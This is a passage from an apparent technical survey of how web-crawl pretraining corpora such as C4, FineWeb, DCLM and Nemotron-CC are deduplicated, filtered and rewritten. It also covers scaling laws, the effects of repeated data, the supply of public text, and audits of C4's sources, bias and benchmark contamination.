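The method misses nearly a quarter of document pairs with a similarity of 0.75 and treats a fifth of pairs with a similarity of 0.6 as duplicates. Using more bands would match more pairs at both levels, and putting more hashes in each band would match fewer.

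How much a builder removes also depends on which documents the program can compare. FineWeb's builders deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that stayed the same for years can appear once per snapshot. DCLM's builders used a different method, which looks for repeated 13-word sequences, and applied it to separate parts of the corpus. Su and colleagues estimate that roughly 80% of both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, consists of near-duplicates, and that only 1.0 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique. For Nemotron-CC, they removed near-duplicates across all 99 snapshots at once and also deleted long passages that were repeated word for word.

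Combining finished corpora brings duplicates back, because many corpora come from the same crawls. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin project merged 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents. Deduplication across the whole collection removed 2.33 billion documents, or about one in eight.

Deduplication can also make a text's origin harder to trace. If 200 newspapers carry the same agency story, the corpus may keep any one of the copies, and the address stored with it may not belong to the publisher that first released the story.

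### Rules and trained quality filters

FineWeb's builders applied most of C4's rules but not the one on end punctuation, which removed too much text. Instead, they dropped pages where very few lines ended with punctuation. They also set limits on page length, the proportion of symbols and repetition, many of which came from DeepMind's published rules.

Yu and colleagues tested the filtering rules of three corpora, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, on the same 18 million English pages, which held 17.7 billion tokens. After deduplication, C4's and FineWeb's rules each left 29% of the tokens, and RefinedWeb's left 40%. The researchers then had a large language model judge 5,000 pages. Depending on the rule, it rated 31 to 65% of the dropped pages as worth keeping. The exact figures would vary with the model's criteria for a useful page, but the rules clearly drop many useful pages.

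Fixed rules do particularly badly on technical pages, where code, formulas and tables look like clutter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the usual rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens from its web pages on science and engineering, code, and mathematics. The model's developers therefore sorted pages by subject first and filtered each group differently.

Trained filters replace such rules with a score learned from examples. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) counts CCNet, a pipeline that Facebook researchers published in 2019, among the early projects to filter by perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* words, in which the model gives the *i*th word the probability *p*ᵢ, it is

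perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*)

CCNet trained a small language model on Wikipedia for each language and used the model's perplexity on each page to sort pages into head, middle and tail groups. If the model gives four words the probabilities 0.1, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, the perplexity is about 32. Pages in the head group read most like Wikipedia. False statements can score well if they are written in an encyclopedic style, and a helpful answer in a chatty forum may score badly.

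DCLM trained a fastText classifier to distinguish good examples from ordinary web pages. The good examples were instructions with model answers and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier scores a page by its words and word pairs, which takes little enough computation to run on billions of pages. DCLM kept about the top-scoring tenth of pages.

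For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's researchers had a large language model rate about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller model on these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3. The instructions to the large model so set the standard for the whole corpus, although that model rated only a tiny part of the text. According to Su and colleagues, the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters each discard about 90% of the data.

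Su and colleagues wanted to discard less text, so they combined three classifiers for Nemotron-CC. One was DCLM's. They trained the other two the way FineWeb-Edu's was trained, using the same 460,000 pages but a different language model's ratings for each. They ranked all pages by each classifier's score, divided each ranking into 20 equal groups numbered 0 to 19, and gave each page the highest of its three group numbers. A page in groups 6, 8 and 14 would get a final score of 14.

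This rule favours pages that any one classifier rates highly. The share of pages scoring 19 would have been 5% if the classifiers had agreed completely and about 14% if their scores had been unrelated. The pages that scored 19 hold 12.6% of the tokens. This is a share of tokens rather than pages, but it suggests that the classifiers often disagreed about which pages were best.

To group the 20 scores into five quality levels, the researchers continued training a partly trained model on a mixture that included pages with one particular score. They repeated this for each score and formed the levels from the model's results on nine tasks. The hen page, with a score of 14, would fall in the middle level. The researchers applied fixed rules only to the lower levels, because the rules had removed 18% of the high-quality text in their earlier test.

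| Corpus | Source of the text | Method of deduplication | Main quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | WET files | Repeated three-sentence passages | Fixed rules |
| CCNet | WET files | Repeated paragraphs | Perplexity against Wikipedia |
| FineWeb | HTML, with trafilatura | MinHash within each snapshot | Fixed rules |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | As for FineWeb | Classifier for educational value |
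| DCLM | HTML, with resiliparse | Repeated 13-word sequences | Fixed rules, then a fastText classifier |
| Nemotron-CC | HTML, with jusText | Near-duplicates and repeated passages across all snapshots | Three classifiers combined |

Most of these classifiers were trained on English. FineWeb2-HQ has separate classifiers for 20 languages, but training each one requires good example texts in that language, which are scarce for many smaller languages.

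Some builders now use quality scores to decide how often a page appears in training, rather than whether to include it. Held describes how Marin's pipeline assigns each document to one of 40 topics and one of five quality bands, which gives 200 groups. The team ran more than 1,000 small training experiments to choose how often to draw from each group. The pipeline's quality thresholds differ between prose, code and mathematics.

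### Rewriting pages with language models

Su and colleagues produced Nemotron-CC's 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens by using a 12-billion-parameter language model to rewrite the pages rated highest and lowest in quality.

The model rewrote 403 billion tokens of poor pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter, producing 336 billion tokens. The researchers also had it rewrite the best pages to get more training text from the same content, since repeating a page many times brings diminishing returns. They gave the model five instructions for these pages: rewrite in the style of Wikipedia, write questions and answers, condense the text, extract its knowledge, and list its main facts. From 451 billion tokens, the model produced 1.54 trillion, about 3.4 times as many.

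The model tended to oversimplify long texts, so the researchers first cut each page into segments of at most 512 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the instruction. Afterwards they removed incomplete results, outputs under 50 tokens, and opening phrases such as "Here is a paraphrased version". They did not rewrite medium-quality pages.

Three methods from 2026 use language models for more of the processing. ReScraper, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, replaces both the extractor and the fixed rules. It takes all the visible text on a page, with numbered lines, and outputs the numbers of the lines to remove as clutter. It then keeps the remaining text unchanged, edits it (only by removing lines or phrases), rewrites it, or deletes the page. Yu and colleagues trained it to rewrite pages that have some educational content but are too badly written to keep.

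On held-out pages, extraction removed 58% of the tokens, and deleting pages removed another six percentage points. Editing and rewriting each removed about one more point. Processing 18 million pages took 494 hours on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, a snapshot of 2.2 billion pages would take about 60,000 hours, which helps explain why builders relied on simple rules for so long.

*DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) divides pages into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens. One model decides whether to drop each chunk, leave it alone or clean it, and writes specific instructions for any rewriting. Other models then clean the text in up to three stages. They can remove useless lines, repair problems such as broken tables and bad grammar, and add explanations or background knowledge to make the text more instructive. About 35% of chunks skip these stages because the first model drops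 them or leaves them alone.

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) describes a method in which a language model receives a page's raw HTML and a plain-language description of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it. From the same set of pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Since a large model is too slow to process the whole web, Liang trained a series of three small models to imitate it. Their decisions to keep or discard a page match the large model's 94.6% of the time. The resulting corpus, Atlantic-CC, has 17.1 trillion tokens.

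### The link between a rewritten text and its source

When a program only deletes text, every remaining word is still the author's, and a search for a distinctive sentence can usually find the original page. Rewriting breaks this link. A model might turn the hen keeper's "Ours have come through nights of minus ten without harm" into "Hens tolerate temperatures of −10 °C". A search for the original sentence would no longer find the text, and one person's experience would be presented as a general fact. Paraphrases can also escape filters that rely on exact matching, such as Marin's, which removes benchmark answers by looking for matching sequences of 13 words.

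Rewriting can also add information that was not on the page. The third stage of DataOrchestra does this deliberately, using knowledge from the rewriting model's training data. When Huang and colleagues prepared the system's training data, they had another model check rewritten examples for invented facts and lost information. In a later comparison on 700,000 documents, their method preserved information and avoided factual errors better than two other rewriting methods. But a language model also judged this comparison, so it could have missed errors that the models share.

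Yu and colleagues compared ReScraper's rewritten pages with their sources using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and found an average of 0.89 out of 1. This suggests that the rewrites preserve the subject matter, but a wrong date or quantity would barely lower the score of a long page. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), each rewritten training sample goes through automated checks and is evaluated by a language model, and people do spot checks.

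Good records can preserve part of the link. ReScraper's published training examples are tagged as extracted, edited or rewritten. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents software that logs every step for each sample, including the reason for any rejection, though the software was designed for the smaller datasets of later training stages. With such a log, an auditor could trace the sentence about −10 °C back to the hen keeper's page, but would still have to compare the two texts to see what the model had changed.

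## What corpus size and filtering do to a language model

Researchers measure a filter's effect on a language model by training copies of the same model on different data and comparing their scores. Raffel and colleagues ran some early tests of this kind with C4.

### C4 against other data

The researchers pretrained the same model on each of six datasets, for about 34 billion tokens each time, then adapted each copy to the same tasks. In the table, GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages.

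| Dataset | Size | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 745 GB | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| C4 with only the language filter | 6.1 TB | 81.46 | 78.78 | 68.04 |
| C4, news sites only | 35 GB | 83.83 | 80.39 | 72.38 |
| Filtered pages that Reddit users had recommended | 17 GB | 84.03 | 81.42 | 71.40 |
| Wikipedia | 16 GB | 81.85 | 81.29 | 68.01 |
| Wikipedia and books | 20 GB | 83.65 | 82.08 | 73.24 |

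The model trained on the unfiltered text scored lowest on six of the study's seven measures and within 0.03 points of the lowest on the seventh, SuperGLUE. The unfiltered text was eight times as large as C4, but the extra size could not help because every training run stopped after 34 billion tokens, less than a quarter of C4. The filters therefore changed only the mix of text in those tokens.

The smaller corpora did best on tests that resembled them. Nearly all of the lead of Wikipedia and books on SuperGLUE came from one reading test, MultiRC, which draws most heavily on fiction. The exact-match score on MultiRC was 25.78 with C4 and 50.93 with Wikipedia and books. Similarly, pretraining on news raised the score on a test about news articles from 68.16 to 73.72. A corpus can therefore look better or worse depending on which tests researchers choose.

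Raffel and colleagues also cut C4 down to small samples and repeated each sample until the model had processed the same 34 billion tokens.

| Distinct tokens | Times repeated | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | None | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.87 | 80.97 | 72.03 |
| 134 million | 256 | 82.62 | 79.78 | 69.97 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.55 | 76.27 | 64.76 |
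| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.34 | 70.92 | 59.29 |

Repeating the text 64 times did little harm, but repeating it 1,024 times did a lot. The model predicted its own training text better when the sample was smaller, which suggests that it was memorising. Raffel and colleagues warned that repetition might harm larger models more. Their training method also deleted different words at random on each pass, so the repeated text did not produce exactly the same training examples each time.

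### A formula for the effect of more data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the effect of size more systematically. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens and fitted this formula, known as a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the predicted loss, the average of the error −ln *p* over the tokens of new text.
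- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss due to the limited amount of training.
- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

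The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and found that the formula did not fit them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. Their corrected version is

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the middle term is 0.182. With 140 billion tokens, the last term is 0.175, so the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.182 + 0.175, or about 2.173. Doubling the tokens multiplies the last term by 2^−0.3658, or 0.776, and doesn't change the other two.

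| Training tokens | Last term | Predicted loss | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 0.175 | 2.173 | |
| 280 billion | 0.135 | 2.134 | 0.039 |
| 560 billion | 0.105 | 2.104 | 0.030 |
| 1.12 trillion | 0.082 | 2.080 | 0.024 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.999 | |

Each doubling of the tokens takes twice as much computation as the one before and lowers the loss by about a fifth less. Doubling the model to 14 billion parameters, instead of doubling the tokens, would also lower the loss from 2.173 by 0.039. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two steps need about the same computation. Since they also lower the loss equally, 20 tokens per parameter is close to the best balance for a fixed compute budget. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best ratio changes with the budget *C* in proportion to *C*^((α−β)/(α+β)).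 With the corrected constants, a tenfold larger budget lowers the ratio by only about 6%.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Gopher, an earlier model trained with a similar amount of computation, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The corrected formula gives losses of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. Although this difference is small, Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

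Developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run after training. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

The formula treats all tokens alike, so a token of spam counts as much as one from a textbook. Its constants come from models trained on one particular mixture of text, for less than one full pass through the data. With a different corpus, *E* and the other constants may change, and so may the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study that found this ratio to be lower for higher-quality data.

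### Web text against curated mixtures

In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) challenged a belief held by many developers in the early 2020s, that web text alone produced weaker models than a mixture with curated sources. They built their corpus, RefinedWeb, only from Common Crawl and left out Wikipedia and other well-known sources. They then trained identical models on RefinedWeb and several other corpora and averaged the models' accuracy on six tasks, without giving them any examples.

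| Corpus | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| RefinedWeb, filtered but not deduplicated | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb, neither filtered nor deduplicated | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |

The Pile is a curated mixture with only 18% web text, but it also contained many duplicates, so its low score does not show that books and papers are poor training data. When Penedo and colleagues applied their filters and deduplication to it, the smaller model's score rose to 55.2%, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to RefinedWeb. Across four existing corpora, deduplication alone always raised the score, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, while filtering alone raised it for three and slightly lowered it for one.

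The experiment shows that well-cleaned web text can match a curated mixture on these tasks. The developers still trained the final Falcon models on 84% web text and 16% curated sources, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

### A competition with a fixed budget

When a new corpus yields a better model, it is often hard to tell whether the improvement came from the corpus or from the model's design and training. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the DCLM competition to separate the two. Entrants select text from a pool of Common Crawl pages, while the organisers fix the model, the training program and the number of training tokens. The full pool holds 240 trillion tokens. The main score, CORE, averages results on 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

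A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens scored 34.2 with C4, 36.9 with RefinedWeb and 44.1 with DCLM-Baseline, the organisers' own corpus. Doubling the number of DCLM-Baseline tokens raised the score to 48.9. Replacing C4 with DCLM-Baseline raised the score about twice as much as doubling the tokens did, and required no extra training compute.

In tests with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, extracting text from the HTML raised the score by at least 3.4 points compared with the WET files used for C4. Adding the trained classifier to the fixed rules raised it by another 2.7 points. Keeping only the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank lowered the score by 1.4 points, so links from other sites were a poor guide to a page's value for training.

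The choice of examples for the classifier mattered even more. Larger models scored 41.0 when the classifier's examples of good text were instructions with answers and popular Reddit explanations, but 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. Many of the benchmark tasks are questions, so training on explanations and answers may help particularly with them. Removing text that overlapped with questions in two major benchmarks did not lower scores on those benchmarks.

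The competition also helps explain the RefinedWeb result. The organisers replaced a third of each web corpus with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and forum answers. This raised C4's score by 2.2 points and RefinedWeb's by 1.4, but lowered DCLM-Baseline's by 1.2. Curated sources seem to help most when the web text is poorly filtered, at least on these tests. The organisers acknowledge that their models were weaker at code and mathematics, and added specialised data on both for their longest run. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% after 15 trillion tokens, with 6.6 times as much computation.

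### Strict filtering and the need for quantity

A filter as strict as DCLM's leaves enough text for a short training run, but a longer run has to repeat it. Su and colleagues compared Nemotron-CC with stricter corpora by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. The corpus under test supplied 73% of the tokens, and the rest were the same in every run.

| Corpus | Distinct tokens from web pages | MMLU | Average of ten tasks |
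|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.0 trillion | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.4 trillion | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 0.6 trillion | 59.0% | 60.1% |

The high-quality subset, supplemented with half a trillion synthetic tokens, performed best in this short test. The full corpus roughly matched DCLM-Baseline but contained more than four times as much distinct text, so Su and colleagues expected it to do better in longer training runs.

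The Nemotron-CC paper also compares Llama 3.1 8B with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, 15 trillion, of which 7.2 trillion came from Nemotron-CC. The Nemotron-CC model scored 70.3% on MMLU against Llama's 65.3%, and averaged 64.7% against 64.2% across all ten tasks. MMLU accounts for almost all of the difference in the averages, since both models average 64.1% on the other nine tasks, with Llama ahead on six of them.

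This shows that Nemotron-CC can support a long training run with competitive results. It is weaker evidence that distinct text was the reason, because the two models also differed in their other data, and the comparison does not include a model trained on DCLM-Baseline for 15 trillion tokens.

Su and colleagues tested synthetic text more directly. They trained one model on data containing eight copies of the best pages, and another on data in which rewritten versions replaced four of those copies. The average score rose from 55.8% to 56.7% with the rewritten versions. Rewriting the worst pages raised the average score from 52.5% to 54.0%, although the MMLU score fell by 1.1 points. They did not check the rewritten text for factual accuracy, and they suggest that errors in it may explain the losses on some tasks.

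### Memorisation and repeated text

Duplicates in a corpus make a model more likely to reproduce its training text word for word. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports an experiment on this with C4. According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for two passes over each of three versions of the corpus: the original, one with no near-duplicate documents, and one with no repeated passages of 50 tokens or more.

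When generating text without a prompt, the two models trained on deduplicated text produced about a tenth as much memorised text as the model trained on the original corpus. Removing near-duplicates had cut the corpus by only 2%, from 177.3 to 173.7 billion tokens. Most of the memorised passages came from advertisements, which sites often copy.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that models trained on a deduplicated version of C4 still memorised some of the passages that were most frequent in the original. The likely reason is that fast deduplication methods such as MinHash miss some duplicates.

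Deliberately repeating a whole corpus is a different case, because every passage appears equally often. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models on subsets of C4 to find out how quickly repeated text loses its value. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion different tokens once.

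They replaced *D* in the scaling law with an effective number of tokens:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* · *R** · (1 − e^(−*R*/*R**))

where *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* the number of passes after the first, and *R** a constant of about 15. For four passes, *R* is 3 and the formula gives 3.7*U*, so the four passes are worth almost as much as four times the text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5*U* and forty are worth 14.9*U*. No number of passes can be worth more than 16*U*.

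By this formula, training on 7.2 trillion tokens drawn from DCLM-Baseline's one trillion distinct tokens would have been equivalent to training on about 6.1 trillion fresh ones. This loss is modest, so the case for Nemotron-CC's extra text is weaker than the token counts suggest. But the estimate assumes that DCLM-Baseline's duplicates are evenly spread, and they probably are not.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the number of useful passes depends on the model and the budget. They compared each repeated run with models of the same size that had gone through fresh data once. Tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones at about

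2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24 passes

where *D* includes the repetitions. Measured values were four to five passes for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for 300.

Studies had disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition of their training text. Chai and Xiong explain that this depends on whether the amount of distinct text grows with the model. With the text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It hardly changed when the text grew in proportion to the model.

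They also found that repetition can do harm, which the formula for *D*′ does not account for. In about a quarter of the runs they could check, the model did worse than after a single pass over the same text. Repeating one part of the corpus several times before moving on to the next also gave a higher loss than repeatedly going through the whole corpus. Most of their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact numbers may not apply to commercial models.

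### Better models or only faster learning

Filtering could raise the level of performance a model can ultimately reach, or it could only help the model reach the same level sooner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, call these effects advancement and acceleration. They argue that advancement is possible only if the unfiltered training data differs from the target, meaning the text or tasks the model has to do well on.

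If the training data and the target have the same distribution, the model with the lowest possible training loss also has the lowest possible loss on the target. With unlimited data, training on all of it would in theory produce that model, so selecting examples could not improve the result. Selection may still save time by favouring more informative examples.

Wang and colleagues compared five methods of choosing how much text to take from each of seven sources, using models of 160 million parameters. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. When the target weighted the sources equally, as the unoptimised training mixture did, the five methods ended between 19.66 and 20.17, compared with 19.71 for the unoptimised mixture. One method was ahead by 3.5 partway through training, but its lead disappeared. When the target was Common Crawl text and the models could train only on the other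 six sources, all five methods lowered perplexity from 49.19 to about 40 or 41, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking.

The benefit of selecting individual examples also depended on the target. In one experiment, each method kept 60% of 5 billion tokens of mathematical web text to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters. When the target was more text of the same kind, no method clearly beat using all of it. When the target was a set of worked mathematics problems, the two methods that used examples of the target raised average accuracy on eight tests from 17.2% to 27.1% and 31.3%. Methods that ranked examples without reference to the target did worse than using all the text.

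This account fits DCLM well. The average web page does not look much like a benchmark question, and DCLM's classifier corrects this mismatch by favouring text that explains things and answers questions. DCLM's gains may therefore last in longer training runs. The account also suggests that a corpus counts as "high-quality" partly because it suits the chosen tests, as Raffel and colleagues' results with fiction and news had indicated.

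Evidence for a permanent advantage is still limited, because no experiment can use unlimited data. A gain that lasts to the end of a small training run could shrink in one a thousand times longer. This may not matter much to a developer with a fixed budget, since reaching the same score with a sixth of the computation is useful even if the advantage is temporary.

### The supply of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that training sets would become about as large as the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more tokens than is optimal under the scaling law. An earlier version, which Muennighoff and colleagues cite, forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024.

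Whether the supply of training text is short in 2026 depends on how strictly developers filter it. DCLM's pool of 240 trillion tokens comes only from crawls before 2023 and is more than ten times as large as the Marin project's training set of 18 trillion tokens. But much of the pool is duplicates, clutter or text in other languages. Nemotron-CC's 4.4 trillion distinct tokens are a better guide to the amount of usable English text in Common Crawl, and that is only about a quarter of the size of Marin's training set. The largest training runs therefore already exceed the supply of filtered English web text, so developers have to repeat it or add other data.

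Passing that limit is less serious than it may seem from the forecast. By the formula for *D*′, four passes over 4.4 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 16 trillion new tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in computer code could double the effective amount of data, even when they tested only ordinary language tasks. Better processing, such as Liang's, extracts more training text from the same pages. Villalobos and colleagues themselves expected synthetic data and more efficient learning to support further progress.

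These methods extend the supply but do not make it unlimited. Repeated text loses its value after enough passes, and rewriting a page adds little information beyond what the page and the rewriting model already contain. Under the scaling law, a shortage would slow progress gradually rather than stop it, because doubling the 7-billion-parameter model's training data from 560 billion to 1.12 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by only about 1%.

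Most languages other than English reached the limit of available text long ago. Muennighoff and colleagues ran some of their tests with only 100 million distinct tokens, which they note is about how much Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian text remains in one multilingual web corpus after filtering. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 5 million parameters.

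## What audits have found in web corpora

Auditors of a corpus as large as C4 use software to count what they can and check samples by hand. Dodge and colleagues carried out one of the first detailed audits of C4 when they released their copies of it in 2021. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues ran one set of analyses on ten corpora so that researchers could compare them.

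### How an audit works

Auditors mostly use four methods, which go wrong in different ways.

| Method | Example | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting metadata | Adding up the tokens from each website | The record may be a poor guide to what the auditor wants to know, such as a server's country for an author's |
| Random sampling | Reading 100 lines of a corpus | Chance, especially with rare content |
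| Classifiers | Flagging toxic sentences | False alarms and misses |
| Exact search | Looking for a test question | Reworded copies |

Counting what a web corpus contains is cheap. Elazar and colleagues ran 22 analyses of C4 in about 47 hours on a rented machine with 224 processors, for about $443, not including the search index. Some of their counts are approximate. A list of every ten-word sequence in a corpus would not fit in memory, so their program stores each count under the sequence's hash value. When two sequences share a value, the program adds their counts together, so its figures for common phrases can be too high.

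For a random sample of *n* items in which a share *p* has some property, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If half the lines in a sample of 100 are of a given type, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. For the same share in a sample of 175,000 pages, it is about 0.2 points. An auditor who finds no example in 100 lines can conclude only that the true share is probably below 3%.

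A larger sample does not reduce a classifier's error rate. If 1% of pages are toxic, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless pages, it will flag about 5.9% of all pages (0.9% + 4.95%), and only about 15% of the flagged pages will be toxic. False alarms make up a larger share of flagged pages when the toxic content is rarer.

### Where C4's pages came from

C4 contains more tokens from patents.google.com than from any other website. Wikipedia, newspapers such as the New York Times, open-access science journals and a stock-tips site are also among the 25 largest sources. Dodge and colleagues note that this list has little in common with the list of most visited websites. They also found about 34 million tokens on 58,394 pages from .mil addresses, which belong to the US military.

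Even C4's largest source, patents.google.com, is a small part of the corpus. Elazar and colleagues put it at less than 0.05% of tokens. That is probably too low, since it implies fewer than 850 tokens for each of the roughly 90,700 patents that Dodge and colleagues counted, and patents usually run to several thousand words. Still, C4 draws on 15.7 million websites, half of which supply fewer than 1,000 tokens each. RedPajama, a corpus built to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model, is much more concentrated, with over 12% of its tokens from the scientific archive arxiv.org.

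To estimate the age of the pages in C4, Dodge and colleagues looked up a million of their addresses in the Internet Archive, which has saved copies of web pages since 1996. The archive had no record of about 35% of the addresses. It first saved 92% of the remaining pages between 2011 and 2019. It sometimes saves a page many months after publication, so some of the text is older than these dates suggest.

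Researchers auditing C4 also traced 175,000 sampled pages to the countries of their servers. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have some of the world's largest English-speaking populations but hosted far fewer pages. India hosted 3.4% as many as the United States, or about 1.7% of the sample. The Philippines hosted 0.1% as many as the United States, Pakistan hosted 0.06%, and Nigeria hosted 0.03%, which is fewer than 30 pages. The audit counted pages by server location, so a Lagos newspaper that rents a server in Virginia counts as American. C4 therefore probably contains more Nigerian writing than the figure implies, though nobody knows how much more.

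### Sentiment in C4 and a model's ethnic bias

Dodge and colleagues also looked for the source of a known bias in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model adapted from T5, which Google had pretrained on C4. They asked the model 294,000 questions, each naming people of two ethnicities and giving no basis for choosing between them. In one, the model had to choose which of two women taking the same classes, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The researchers counted a choice as favouring a group if the model picked that group for a good quality or the other group for a bad one. The model favoured "Jewish" in 67.1% of cases and "Arab" in 37.0%.

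*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) counted the positive and negative words around "Jewish" and "Arab" in every C4 paragraph that contained either word. Of the words that expressed sentiment, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs with "Jewish" and 65.7% in paragraphs with "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera.

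The direction of the gap matches the model's bias, but the evidence that one caused the other is weak. The size of the gap depends heavily on which list of positive and negative words the researchers used, and with two other lists it fell to 2.0 and 1.4 points. They compared only two of the 15 ethnicities, chosen because the model treated them very differently and the words were easy to search for. A paragraph about a war contains many negative words even if its author is sympathetic to the people it describes. UnifiedQA was also trained on other data after C4. Dodge and colleagues say that they have not shown a causal link. Showing one would require training the same model on versions of the corpus with different amounts of such text.

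### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It affects tests that researchers post online and tests made from material already on the web. A contaminated model may score well by remembering answers.

Auditors search for contamination in two main ways. With exact matching, they look for the whole test item, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. With n-gram overlap, they look for any run of *n* consecutive words that the item shares with the corpus. Suppose a test includes the question, "A ferry leaves the island at noon and sails at 12 knots. How far has it gone by three o'clock?" If a website has the same question with 15 knots, exact matching misses it. The longest run the two versions share is ten words, so a search for eight-word runs finds the copy and a search for 13-word runs does not.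 Shorter runs also produce more false alarms, because unrelated pages share common phrases. Neither method finds a translation or a thorough paraphrase.

Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of inputs from the GLUE test sets and several others. QNLI, in which a model must decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question, had both the lowest share of inputs in C4 (1.8%, for the questions) and the highest (53.6%, for the sentences). The sentences are common on the web because people copy Wikipedia, but a model trained on one has not necessarily seen the question paired with it.

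Elazar and colleagues used a stricter test that counted an item only if all its parts appeared in the same document. The two audits give very different results for the same benchmarks in C4:

| Test set | First part found | Second part found | Both in one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (sentence, question) | 53.6% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| RTE (two sentences) | 6.0% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| MNLI (premise, hypothesis) | 15.2% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
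| STS-B (two sentences) | 18.3% | 18.6% | 3.5% |

Most of the overlap in the first two columns therefore comes from shared source material rather than from copies of the tests. Overlap with C4 is more serious for tests that require a model to write text, because the corpus may contain the answers themselves. In XSum, a test of summarising news articles in one sentence, 15.5% of the correct summaries appear word for word in C4.

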